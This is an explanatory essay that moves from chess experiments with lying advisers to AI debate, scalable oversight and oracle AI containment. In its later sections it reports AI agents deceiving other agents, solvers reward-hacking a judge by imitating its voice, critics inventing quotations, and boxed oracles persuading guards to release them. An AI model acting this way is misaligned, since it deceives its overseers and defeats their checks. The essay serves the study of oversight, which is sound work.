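Nobody can give a beginner a checked proof for every move of a chess game, so in practice the beginner has to listen to advisers argue and decide whom to believe. In autumn 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, proposed testing how well people do this. A weak player would get advice from three much better players, two of them lying. The experiment would measure whether the advice improved the weak player's results.

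Yudkowsky had AI research in mind. Some researchers hope that AI systems will do much of the work on alignment, the problem of making powerful AI pursue the goals people intend. Systems that might not be honest would then make proposals that people could not have produced themselves, and people would have to judge them. In the test, the weak player stands for those people and the advisers stand for the AI systems.

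Zane, who organised the games, added the condition that the opponent should reliably beat the advisee and reliably lose to the advisers, so that a win would suggest the advice had helped. One reader pointed out that a loss would then prove little, because the advisee would probably have lost anyway. A loss to an opponent weaker than the advisee would be much stronger evidence against the advice.

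Zane based the other rules on the comparison with AI. The advisers could not use engines, because they had to give their own reasoning or a lie that passed for it. Zane also preferred not to tell the liars who else was lying, since separate AI systems probably could not read each other's code. The advisers could not settle an argument by playing test games, because people have no second world where they can test an alignment plan first.

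### Two games

Both games took place in a single sitting, with the players and advisers talking in a group chat. The opponent was a version of Komodo, a chess program, set to play at an amateur level.

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Advisee | Alex, rated roughly 800–900 | Max, new to chess |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, perhaps 1200–1300 | Komodo 10, officially 1400 but probably weaker |
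| Advisers | Roughly 1500–1600 | Roughly 1900 |
| Time used | 2.5 hours of 3 | Just over 2 hours of 3 |
| Result | Alex won | Max lost |

Zane guessed the ratings for the first game on the US Chess Federation scale, and those for the second come from Chess.com, so the columns are not directly comparable. If the guesses are right, Alex alone would have scored about 0.09 points per game against Komodo, and an adviser playing alone would have scored about 0.85.

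In the first game, Zane was the honest adviser, and two LessWrong users, Aphyer and Adam Yedidia, were the liars. According to *Deception Chess*, the liars began by suggesting good opening moves to avoid giving themselves away. The first serious mistake came on move 17, when Adam suggested pushing a pawn to a square where White could not defend it. Zane checked two replies, missed the one Komodo played, and barely objected.

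On move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended putting the queen on an aggressive central square. Aphyer thought this was clearly the best move, so he argued against it, warning that the queen might get trapped and that the idea was probably a plot by Zane. Alex played a quieter queen move. An engine later showed that the queen could have been trapped and that the quiet move was best. Aphyer's made-up warning had saved Alex from a blunder that might have lost the game.

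Komodo then gave away a pawn for nothing and soon lost its queen. Aphyer had planned to build trust by being almost entirely honest, then betray Alex late in the game, but the game ended before he could. He thought he could probably have sabotaged Alex if Komodo had held out another 15 moves. At the end, Alex thought there was a 70 per cent chance that Aphyer was the honest adviser.

In the second game, Conor Bekaert was honest, and Blake Young and Henri Lemoine were lying. Max played Black. Komodo gave away a pawn on move 5, but Max was unfamiliar with chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one his advisers suggested. On move 17, Conor strongly recommended exchanging queens, but Max followed the two liars instead.

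By move 22, the two queens were attacking each other and Max's knight could take a rook. Blake told him to take the rook. Conor insisted this was a horrible blunder, but time was short and Max took it at once. Komodo captured his queen and checkmated him 12 moves later. Refuting Blake's advice took only one move, so even a beginner could have checked it by asking what White could capture next.

Max said afterwards that he had been sure Blake was lying. He had not realised there were two liars, but once Zane told him, he correctly named Henri with 90 per cent confidence. Max had nevertheless lost, while the advisee who trusted a liar had won. Knowing that an adviser is lying doesn't help much if the advisee acts on the advice anyway, and trusting a liar does little harm while the advice is still good.

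Alex had concentrated on judging the moves instead of testing the advisers. He avoided positions that looked risky, even when advisers strongly recommended them, and took it as a good sign when all three agreed. Relying on agreement makes sense when one of the three must be honest, because the honest adviser is then among those recommending the move. It doesn't protect against the honest adviser's own mistakes, such as Zane's failure to object on move 17.

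Alex also said that the advisers showed him good moves he would never have considered, and that judging a suggestion was much easier than finding a move. Plans to use AI for alignment research similarly depend on checking being easier than finding. Alex doubted that his success would carry over to a larger gap in ability.

### Cross-examining two written advisers

A whole game is an inefficient test of lying, because a deceiver may need to lie on only two or three moves. Richard Willis, another LessWrong user, therefore proposed using single positions where the best move was hard to see. In *AI debate*, posted in November 2023, Willis wrote the arguments of two imaginary AI advisers, one honest and one deceptive, and asked readers to choose between their moves.

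In the first position, readers saw only a fixed exchange of arguments. Five of them gave a move or a preference, and three sided with the deceptive adviser. One of the three, rated 2100, called the honest adviser's criticism of the other move "total nonsense", though Willis believed it. Another began to distrust the honest adviser for leaving out a strong move that the reader had found. Stockfish later confirmed that this move was best.

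One of the two readers who chose correctly did so partly because the deceptive adviser had ignored some of the opponent's replies. The other guessed that Willis had taken the less natural move from a computer, which is a clue about Willis rather than about chess. Willis acknowledged that the position was a poor choice because both moves left Black better off.

In the second position, readers could question the advisers. The honest adviser, C, recommended a modest pawn move to defend another pawn, and the deceptive one, D, recommended a more aggressive pawn advance. A player rated about 1450 questioned both at length. As a bluff, the player claimed to distrust both advisers and to be choosing between two other moves, and demanded a quick opinion on those. The player decided to trust D, with 75 per cent confidence.

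| White's move | Engine's evaluation |
|---|---|
| C's move | +2 |
| Either of the moves in the bluff | 0 |
| D's move | −2 |

The evaluations are measured roughly in pawns, so White lost the equivalent of about four pawns by trusting D. If the player had followed through on the bluff, the position would have been level.

D's central argument was that if Black answered the advance by capturing a pawn, White could give a bishop check and win a rook for a bishop or knight through a series of forced moves. The moves were legal and the piece count was right, but Black would have the better position at the end. When C answered the bluff, it described the same series of moves after a different first move and said that White would win material but Black would be slightly better. The player did not connect this with D's argument. All the player's traps for the advisers concerned another reply by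 Black, so the questions never tested the false claim.

Willis thought that asking C about D's main argument would at least have shown that the two disagreed, though the player would still have had to decide which to believe. Even after seeing the engine's evaluation and looking six moves ahead, the player could not understand why Black was winning. The player concluded that 75 per cent had been far too confident, and that finding the mistake would have taken at least two more questions to C.

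Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found a similar problem in a larger experiment. Participants who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong, so checking advice can raise confidence without improving accuracy.

### Why honest advice can look dishonest

The liars in both games gave good advice when it suited them, which is the pooling that reputation models predict. The games also showed that honest advisers make mistakes and recommend strange moves, a difficulty those models mostly leave out. On move 30 of the first game, Zane wanted to give up a pawn to reach a simple winning ending, but nobody trusted the sacrifice and Alex played something else. Zane later wondered whether an honest adviser should sometimes withhold correct suggestions that look suspicious, but thought this a risky habit.

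One reader proposed a more open version of the same idea. The adviser could say which move is best, admit that it looks suspicious, and offer a safer alternative. An advisee who chose the alternative would lose only the difference between the two moves. This works if the safer move is nearly as good, but a hostile adviser could present a bad move as the safer one in the same way.

Lying advisers face difficulties too. In the first game, Adam suggested a pointless king move that everyone thought was terrible. He felt he had to keep recommending it, since an honest adviser would not change their mind just because two known liars and a weaker player disagreed. By then, Alex had almost stopped trusting him.

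Some of the most effective deceptions involve leaving things out. Chris Land, a FIDE Master (two levels below grandmaster), describes showing students three possible moves and asking which is best. They compare the three carefully and miss a fourth that gives checkmate at once. A deceptive adviser could likewise truthfully recommend a weak move as better than several weaker ones and never mention the strong one. Land also warns that against a reasonably strong opponent, almost any human advice will look deceptive, even when it is honest.

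Giving reasons can help a liar as much as an honest adviser. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) tested this with 1,192 people, who rated how much they believed true and false news headlines before and after an AI system commented on them. GPT-3, a language model that is now very old, generated the false explanations when told to explain why true headlines were false and false ones true. The deceptive explanations were more convincing than the honest ones.

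Arguing about concrete moves gives the honest side a better chance, because a false claim may have a short refutation. But the advisee must be able to follow the moves. In the second game, the advisers could seldom discuss more than one or two moves ahead with Max, so they argued about general strategy, which made it harder for Conor to show that his suggestions were better. Willis had a similar problem. There were too many possible continuations for an argument about specific lines to settle anything, and both advisers could appeal to general principles equally well.

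### Winning trust by disagreeing

An adviser can sometimes gain influence without being right. *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence* (Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues, 2021) studied two advisers competing for one client. In each of 20 rounds, the client hires an adviser to bet on black or white. Both advisers see the same evidence about which colour is more likely, and the client hears both recommendations before learning which colour won.

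In their mathematical model, the client gives each adviser a weight and hires the one with the larger weight. After each round, adviser 1's weight becomes

w₁c₁² / (w₁c₁² + w₂c₂²),

where w₁ and w₂ are the old weights and c₁ and c₂ are the probabilities that the two advisers gave to the colour that won. If both made the same prediction, the weights stay as they were.

Suppose the hired adviser has a weight of 0.8 and gives black a probability of 5/9. If the ignored adviser agrees, nothing changes, whichever colour wins. If the ignored adviser instead says that white is certain and white wins, the hired adviser's weight falls to

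0.8 × (4/9)² / (0.8 × (4/9)² + 0.2 × 1²) ≈ 0.44,

and the client switches. One lucky contradiction is enough to overturn a lead of four to one. An adviser who is already being ignored has little to lose by trying.

Kurvers and colleagues programmed one adviser to be honest and one to be strategic. The strategic adviser told the truth whenever the participant hired it. When the participant ignored it and the evidence was weak, it recommended with medium confidence the opposite of what the evidence suggested. It was never more likely than the honest adviser to be right.

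Across seven preregistered studies with 802 participants, people increasingly chose the strategic adviser as the rounds went on. In one study of 160 people, the effect was strongest when the evidence was weakest. In that condition, the odds of choosing the strategic adviser grew by about 10 per cent each round (an estimated coefficient of 0.10). Starting from even odds, the chance of choosing it would reach about 87 per cent by the last round. Most of the other effects were smaller, and in one study of 45 people the coefficient was 0.01 and not statistically significant. Pairs who had to discuss and agree on an adviser also came to favour the strategic one, with a coefficient of 0.05.

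The strategy works because people tend to leave an adviser after a loss, especially if the other adviser disagreed. When a participant hires the honest adviser and loses, the strategic one has often given the opposite advice and looks right. A participant who loses with the strategic adviser has no reason to switch, because the honest one has usually given the same wrong advice.

The participants lost nothing by this, because the strategic adviser lied only when they were not following it, but a hostile oracle could use the influence it had gained to do harm later. The method should work less well in chess, because a player never finds out what would have happened after the move they rejected, whereas the lottery shows whether the ignored adviser was right. Still, a player whose position has just collapsed may well remember who recommended a different move, and Alex did note who had recommended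 the moves that went badly.

### How much the games can show

Two games are far too few to estimate how often lying advisers win. Measuring an advisee's win rate to within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence takes about 100 games. At two and a half hours each, those games would occupy an advisee and three advisers for about 250 hours. There was also no comparison game in which all three advisers were honest, so nobody can tell how much of Max's defeat was due to the liars and how much to his inexperience.

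Readers disagreed about whether the player's confusion over notation spoiled the second game. One argued that people who rely on AI will also be confused and short of time, and that preventing simple mistakes is part of an adviser's job. Honest advisers could have stopped to explain the notation, and it would be useful to know whether fear of the liars kept them from doing so. Another replied that a player who keeps misreading moves would lose even with three honest advisers, and compared the game to giving a difficult programming task to a grandmother who had never written code. Both points seem right. The confusion is realistic, but a test that includes it measures more than the ability to detect lies.

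Time pressure is easier to defend as part of the test, since people may have to act on AI advice quickly. But it helped Blake, whose worst suggestion came when Max felt he could not stop to think. A slower game might have given Conor time to point at the queen.

The choice of opponent probably made the liars' task harder. Weak chess programs rarely set traps, so the liars had to persuade the advisee to make a mistake instead of keeping quiet about a threat. Komodo's blunders in the first game left Aphyer with no time to carry out his plan. A human opponent, or a program trained to exploit human weaknesses, would give liars more opportunities to deceive by staying silent.

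The rule against test games favoured the liars, but it was hard to enforce. If one adviser says that a move loses a knight, another replies that White then wins the queen, and the first finds a defence, they are already playing out the game. With enough time, they could argue through every move to the end, and a liar could win only by finding good moves. Real plans can seldom be tested this way. Readers suggested limiting each adviser to one recommendation and one answer. This would make chess more like the situation it was meant to model, but it would also take away the honest adviser's best way of exposing a lie.

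The experiments also differed from the chess oracle problem because the advisees had three advisers and knew, or should have known, that exactly one was honest. One reader proposed a version with a single adviser who has a secret goal, in which the advisee plays ten games against an equally strong opponent. That would be much closer to the setup of Miller and colleagues, and ten games would at least begin to show whether the advice helped.

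### Later versions with language models

No larger series of games with human players seems to have followed. Zane proposed a set of isolated puzzles, and Land posted rules for a similar game in January 2024. Another reader suggested replacing everyone with language models and giving the advisers chess engines of different strengths, which would make hundreds of games easy to run. But the results might not apply to people if the finding in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also holds in chess.

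The closest later experiments use language models and a different format. *Under the Influence* (2026) compares how AI agents behave with a malicious adviser, a benevolent adviser and no adviser. The condition with no adviser provides the baseline that the chess games lacked.

*Four Bridges* (2026) studies a game in which only one AI agent knows which room is deadly. The share of runs in which the informed agent deceived the others ranged from 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 per cent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. At least one uninformed agent entered the deadly room in 94 per cent of all runs. This happened about as often when the informed agent honestly steered the others away without saying why, and the rate differed only when it disclosed what it knew.

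## Debate before a weaker judge

Zane's rules stopped the advisers from settling an argument by playing test games. Without that restriction, a beginner could judge between two perfect players who disagree about a position. Suppose one says that White can force a win and the other denies it. They play on from that position, with the first player as White. If White can force a win, a perfect player will do so against any defence, and the beginner only has to recognise checkmate.

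*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed supervising AI systems in the same way, using the board game Go as an example. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good, but a second copy of the program can look for the best reply, and the two copies can play on until the game ends and the novice can see who has the higher score. In the general version, two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each system only for winning.

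A hostile oracle that plays both sides of a test game can defend badly on purpose. Debate removes this weakness by giving the defence to an opponent who gains by refuting the claim.

### What perfect debaters could show

The full reason why White wins may be a tree of 30⁸⁰ continuations, and the beginner sees only one of them. That one is good evidence because each side chose the moves that were best for it. The claim that White wins has the form

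there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ … such that H(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = yes,

where the x's are the moves of White and Black in turn, and H is the judge's check at the end. By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE has this form, with a polynomial number of moves and a check that takes polynomial time. One debater chooses the odd-numbered moves and the other the even-numbered ones. If both play perfectly, the side that is right wins, so a weak judge can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE.

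Debaters only have to play chess, while the single prover in Shamir's theorem has to do more to reach the same class. A second debater also helps when the answer depends on human opinion. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that Shamir's theorem fails in general for computations that consult a "black box" such as a person's judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-prover methods for some of these computations.

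Debaters can also settle questions outside games. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. The judge asks how many there are up to 500. If she correctly says 95, she is committed to 74 in the upper half, where there are only 73. Bob points to the upper half, the judge asks Alice to split her count for that half in the same way, and they repeat this. After about ten rounds, Alice is making a false claim about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

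Bob can do this only because he can count the primes in each half himself. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't cover the case where Bob knows that Alice is wrong but can't locate her error.

### Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie

For debaters with limited power, the proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, and they ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns revealing pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time.

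The liar had to commit to one wrong digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest debater's success rate fell to 74.4 per cent. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not invent any, so the experiment left out most of what makes lying effective.

Chess shows how the claim can fail. At eleven early points in the 262-move win with rook and knight, only one move keeps the win. A debater who truthfully says that White wins, and who finds each of these moves with probability 0.95, will find all eleven just 57 per cent of the time. The liar plays Black and only has to survive until White makes a mistake. If two strong but imperfect engines debated this position, the judge would probably see a draw and believe the liar.

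A debate may also be too short to reach the end of the game. Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that a question is too hard to settle in time. With a limit of 100 moves, the debater could prove this by avoiding defeat for 100 moves. The judge would then learn that the question was still open, which is better than a wrong answer.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. They found several dishonest tactics and changed the rules to stop them. For example, a liar could use an ambiguous word and decide later what it had meant, so they let the opponent question a copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had continued. But they found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, long arguments for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are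 wrong and neither debater knows which.

Suppose the question is whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime. Both debaters know from a quick test that it is not, but nobody can find its factors. The liar argues that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains none. If only one of these claims is false, the honest debater has to guess which. If the guess is right, the liar divides that range into ten smaller ones, and the honest debater has to guess again. The chance of guessing correctly three times in a row is one in 1,000, and a number this large would need hundreds of rounds.

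Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factors are very hard to find. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build one, the liar keeps choosing plausible subclaims that would be true if the answer were right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. After enough of these, the liar is either defending something true or has many false assumptions to argue from.

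Honest arguments can be long too, and a dishonest opponent can always claim there is a mistake somewhere. Checking a few steps at random does little to separate honest arguments from obfuscated ones, because it will usually miss a single flaw. The same could happen in chess. An engine might recognise a type of position as nearly always lost but be unable to find the winning attack. If its opponent listed 1,000 attacking plans with a defence to each, the engine could report only that one of the defences probably fails.

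Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate is reliable only if the argument is short enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would overturn it. Two later methods each develop one of these cases.

### Writing out the whole argument

The doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras applies to arguments that a debater can write out in full. One debater writes every step, the other points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

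Proving a forced mate in five moves requires about 810,000 lines of play. One oracle could write them all out, and a second could search them for a line where Black escapes. The beginner would look only at that line. An obfuscated argument cannot work here, because the second oracle can check every line.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to work through the argument, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge has to check only a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. They assume that a person with enough time could have checked the whole argument, and that the debaters can predict what that person would say about each step.

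They also cover judgments people disagree on. In their example, a debater reviews research on caffeine and learning and says three in four people would find one study flawed. If the other debater objects, the judge asks a sample of people. The number of people the judge must ask grows with the square of the conclusion's sensitivity to small errors in such estimates.

The method fails when the argument is too long to write out, as it would be for a mate in 20. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why expanding only the disputed parts doesn't solve this. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps that it understands, but each would take another 1,000 steps to explain to a person, so the full explanation would take a million. If the opponent could pick one original step to be explained, the debate would need only 2,000 steps. But a liar could then include a false step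 among the original 1,000 that neither debater could locate, and the problem of obfuscation would return.

The post suggests letting the liar's opponent set similar problems to which the opponent already knows the answer. For instance, the opponent could multiply two large primes and ask the liar to factor the product. If the liar failed, the judge would have reason to doubt its claims to know where there are no factors. This idea works for some kinds of problem but not others.

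### Putting probabilities on the steps

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require the honest debater to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her argument into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses an estimate and says whether she thinks it is too high or too low. They repeat this for the chosen subclaim until they reach something a person can judge. In each round, Alice earns points if Bob's new estimates contradict his old one in the direction she predicted. In the last round, the person's judgment replaces Bob's new estimates.

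In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to. He therefore gives each of Alice's claims a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she cannot reliably profit by challenging any of these estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that an honest Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to almost no reward on average, using a limited amount of extra computation.

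This protection puts honest provers at a disadvantage. Suppose the number is prime and all ten claims are true. A dishonest Bob could give the same estimates, and each would be only ten percentage points too low. Alice would get only a small reward for correcting him, even though his errors together turn a true conclusion into a false one.

The proof that an honest Alice can win therefore requires her argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. If ten claims must all be true, ρ is 10, because one error placed at random gives each claim a 10 per cent chance of being wrong but always overturns the conclusion. By contrast, if eight of 12 studies find that a drug works, two of those eight must be wrong to remove the majority. If the two are chosen at random, each of the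 eight has a one in four chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4.

An honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1 / ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of times the argument divides. If d is 3, this minimum is 1/256 for the drug studies but only 1/10,000 for the ten claims. When the reward is smaller, developers have to run more debates to get a clear training signal. Bob's work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so Alice can make only a few at a time.

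If no stable argument exists, the method rejects Alice even when she is right. This is the safer mistake, but it makes the method unsuitable for proving a forced win in chess, where a single good defence refutes the whole claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for arguments of that kind and keeping the estimator for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Their guarantees also concern average rewards, so the judge may still be wrong in a particular debate. (The July 2026 version corrects an error in how an earlier one defined stability.)

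### Debate compared with consultancy

The obvious alternative to debate is consultancy, in which the judge hears one adviser argue for one answer. How well it works depends on how often the adviser is right. Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 80 per cent of wrong ones. If the adviser is right nine times in ten, the judge reaches the right verdict 83 per cent of the time. This falls to 55 per cent if the adviser is right half the time, and to 20 per cent if the adviser is always wrong.

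*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, reports the largest recent experiment with human judges, with 507 judgments across several formats. People chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, such as mirror life. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy as a consultant, and chose again. The researchers assigned the consultant each statement to argue for equally often, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50 per cent.

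Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate. After a consultancy it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance, but people became more confident. The result favours debate, though less strongly than the 16-point gain suggests, because the debate group started out less accurate than guessing and was still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time afterwards. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3 per cent.

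Language models benefited less consistently as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading debates, while the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. The stronger models had probably already learned many of the facts, so the debates gave them less new information.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) made consultancy a fairer comparison for debate by letting the adviser argue for its own answer. In the debates, a critic then agreed or disagreed with that answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, and how much debate improved the judge's score over consultancy. The score averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge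 cannot score well by accepting every answer.

| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 |
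| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |

The last two results are indistinguishable from no effect, and the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

Where debate helped, it helped mainly when the adviser was wrong. Judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. On the puzzles, an adviser's explanation helped judges recognise correct answers but also persuaded them to accept more wrong ones. Consultancy is therefore adequate when the adviser is right. In the programming tests, a second consultant could not replace a critic, because it added another argument for an answer without checking the first argument.

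The gap in ability does not explain which pairs benefited. The third and fourth pairs in the table have almost the same gap, about nine points, but very different results. Elasky and colleagues found that in the three successful pairs, the critic was better at recognising wrong answers than the judge was alone, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge did less checking once a critic was present. gpt-oss-20B verified the answer itself in 82 per cent of its correct verdicts with a consultant, but in only 31 per cent with a debate. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a beginner who repeats the critic's opinion without looking at the board would gain nothing if the critic is no better than the beginner.

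The critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit. Judges who saw no rebuttals gave the same verdict as those who did in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. In a chess game, the first reply rarely settles anything. The difference probably reflects the kind of task, since one input on which a program fails is enough to show that the program is wrong.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) gave each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater trying to win the judge over, then compared both ratings with the model's general ability. On questions that people often answer wrongly, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. On another set of yes-or-no questions, neither skill changed much with ability.

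They then estimated how well a chain of judges might work, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. With the best number of steps, the chain had a 51.7 per cent chance of bridging a 400-point gap in general ability, which is far from safe. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent scores only about 9 per cent, so supervising across such a gap is still much easier than winning across it.

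Engels and colleagues assume that the debaters really oppose each other. Two hostile oracles that both wanted the advisee to lose could cooperate instead. One could recommend a losing move, and the other could attack it with an argument that was easy to refute. Awarding points for winning the debate would give them a reason to oppose each other only if they cared more about the points than about making the advisee lose.

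These newer studies help explain a disagreement from 2024. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found much smaller benefits when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Quoting a hidden passage gives the judge new evidence, which is easier than correcting the judge's reasoning about evidence it already has. Chess is the second kind of problem, because the beginner can see the whole board.

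### Debaters trained to win

Most of these debaters had no practice at deceiving their judge. They argued for their own answers or defended an assigned side because they were instructed to. Their success rates are therefore weak evidence of how a debater would perform after learning from thousands of attempts which false arguments a particular judge accepts.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did train their debaters, using difficult mathematics problems and a weaker model that judged whether each solution was correct. A single model learned to play both the solver, which earned points when the judge accepted its solution, and the critic, which earned points when the judge rejected that solution. For comparison, they trained another solver without a critic. The researchers kept the correct answers out of the training and used them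 to check whether the judge was being fooled.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by adding comments that imitated the judge's voice. About 90 per cent of its answers contained such comments by the time training was 30 per cent complete. The judge accepted more and more solutions while their accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

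The solver without a critic peaked at 72.6 per cent accuracy, and the solver with one peaked at 74.7 per cent. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point difference between the peaks, because developers who lack the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote at great length and won almost every time, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. They told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but these critics earned points only for rejections and had almost stopped confirming solutions by the end. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made the weaker judge more reliable, although rebuttals had added nothing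 in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

Another test bears directly on whether refuting is easier than lying. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to persuade the judge of the correct verdict, using the true answers to reward it. The critic improved only slowly. The same model could learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones accurately, so the harder part was getting the judge to accept the truth. Conor had the same difficulty when he told Max not to take the rook.

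Finally, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. It obeyed at first, but during training it learned to ignore the instruction because correct solutions earned more points. This suggests that training can overcome bad instructions, but it is a weak test of bad goals, because a hostile oracle could hide its goals until training was over.

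## From chess to a superintelligent adviser

Since training may fail to reveal a hostile adviser, some researchers have sought ways to limit the harm one could do. Their best-known proposal is oracle AI, a superintelligent system that can only answer questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to Nick Bostrom. The chess oracle is a small model of such a system, and how much people can learn from it about a superintelligent oracle depends on how closely the world resembles chess.

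### An AI that only answers questions

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom analysed the proposal in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). Their oracle would run on an isolated machine, control no robots or factories, and exchange text messages with its users. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, contrasts an oracle with a "genie", which carries out its owner's wishes, and a "sovereign", which acts on its own goals.

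The companion paper argues that a safe oracle should be much easier to specify than a safe AI that acts in the world. If libertarians, communists and religious groups each built an AI to act for them, each group would give it different values. But they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately.

The main danger is that the oracle might persuade someone to release it. Yudkowsky tested this informally by playing a confined AI, with another person as the guard, who would earn $10 for keeping him confined. He persuaded the guard to release him in three of five attempts, and a superintelligence would presumably do better. An oracle could also provide a brilliant design with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dared to switch it off.

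The paper suggests that users could restrict the oracle to answering "yes", "no" or "undetermined", and reset it after each run so that it cannot carry out long plans. They could also ask only questions that they could answer themselves, given enough time, and check a random selection of the answers. If they check 1,000 and find no mistakes, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of its answers are wrong. They should choose which answers to check only after the oracle has given them, so that it cannot save its lies for questions that will escape checking. But a single lie would probably still go undetected, and this method excludes questions that people could never answer themselves, even though answering those is the best reason for building a superintelligence.

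Users could also put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate. A lie would then succeed only if every oracle happened to tell it. If two oracles each picked at random from the same 100 plausible lies, they would agree 1 per cent of the time. However, this precaution conflicts with restricting the oracles to "yes" or "no", because a yes-or-no question has only one false answer.

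Bostrom returned to the subject in *Superintelligence*, which also contains his principle of deference. He pointed out that people could use even an oracle they distrust for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as proving a theorem.

### An oracle that earns its reward unread

An oracle can manipulate people only if they read its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, used this fact to design a "counterfactual oracle", which earns a reward only when nobody reads what it has written. For example, an investor might ask what profit a company will make next year:

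1. The oracle writes down a prediction, which nobody sees yet.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the prediction for good, perhaps one time in 100. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero. Only then does the investor read the prediction.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the prediction. An automatic system waits for the company's results, compares them with the prediction and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

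In symbols, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the actual profit, o is the prediction and S is a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the value they really expect. One example is −(F − o)². If the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 10, a prediction of 7 scores −9 on average and a prediction of 10 scores −18.

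The oracle gains nothing by writing a message that would trick the investor into releasing it. If the investor reads the message, the oracle's reward is zero whatever the message contains, and if the message is erased, nobody reads it. The oracle therefore does best by predicting the profit the company would make if nobody saw the prediction.

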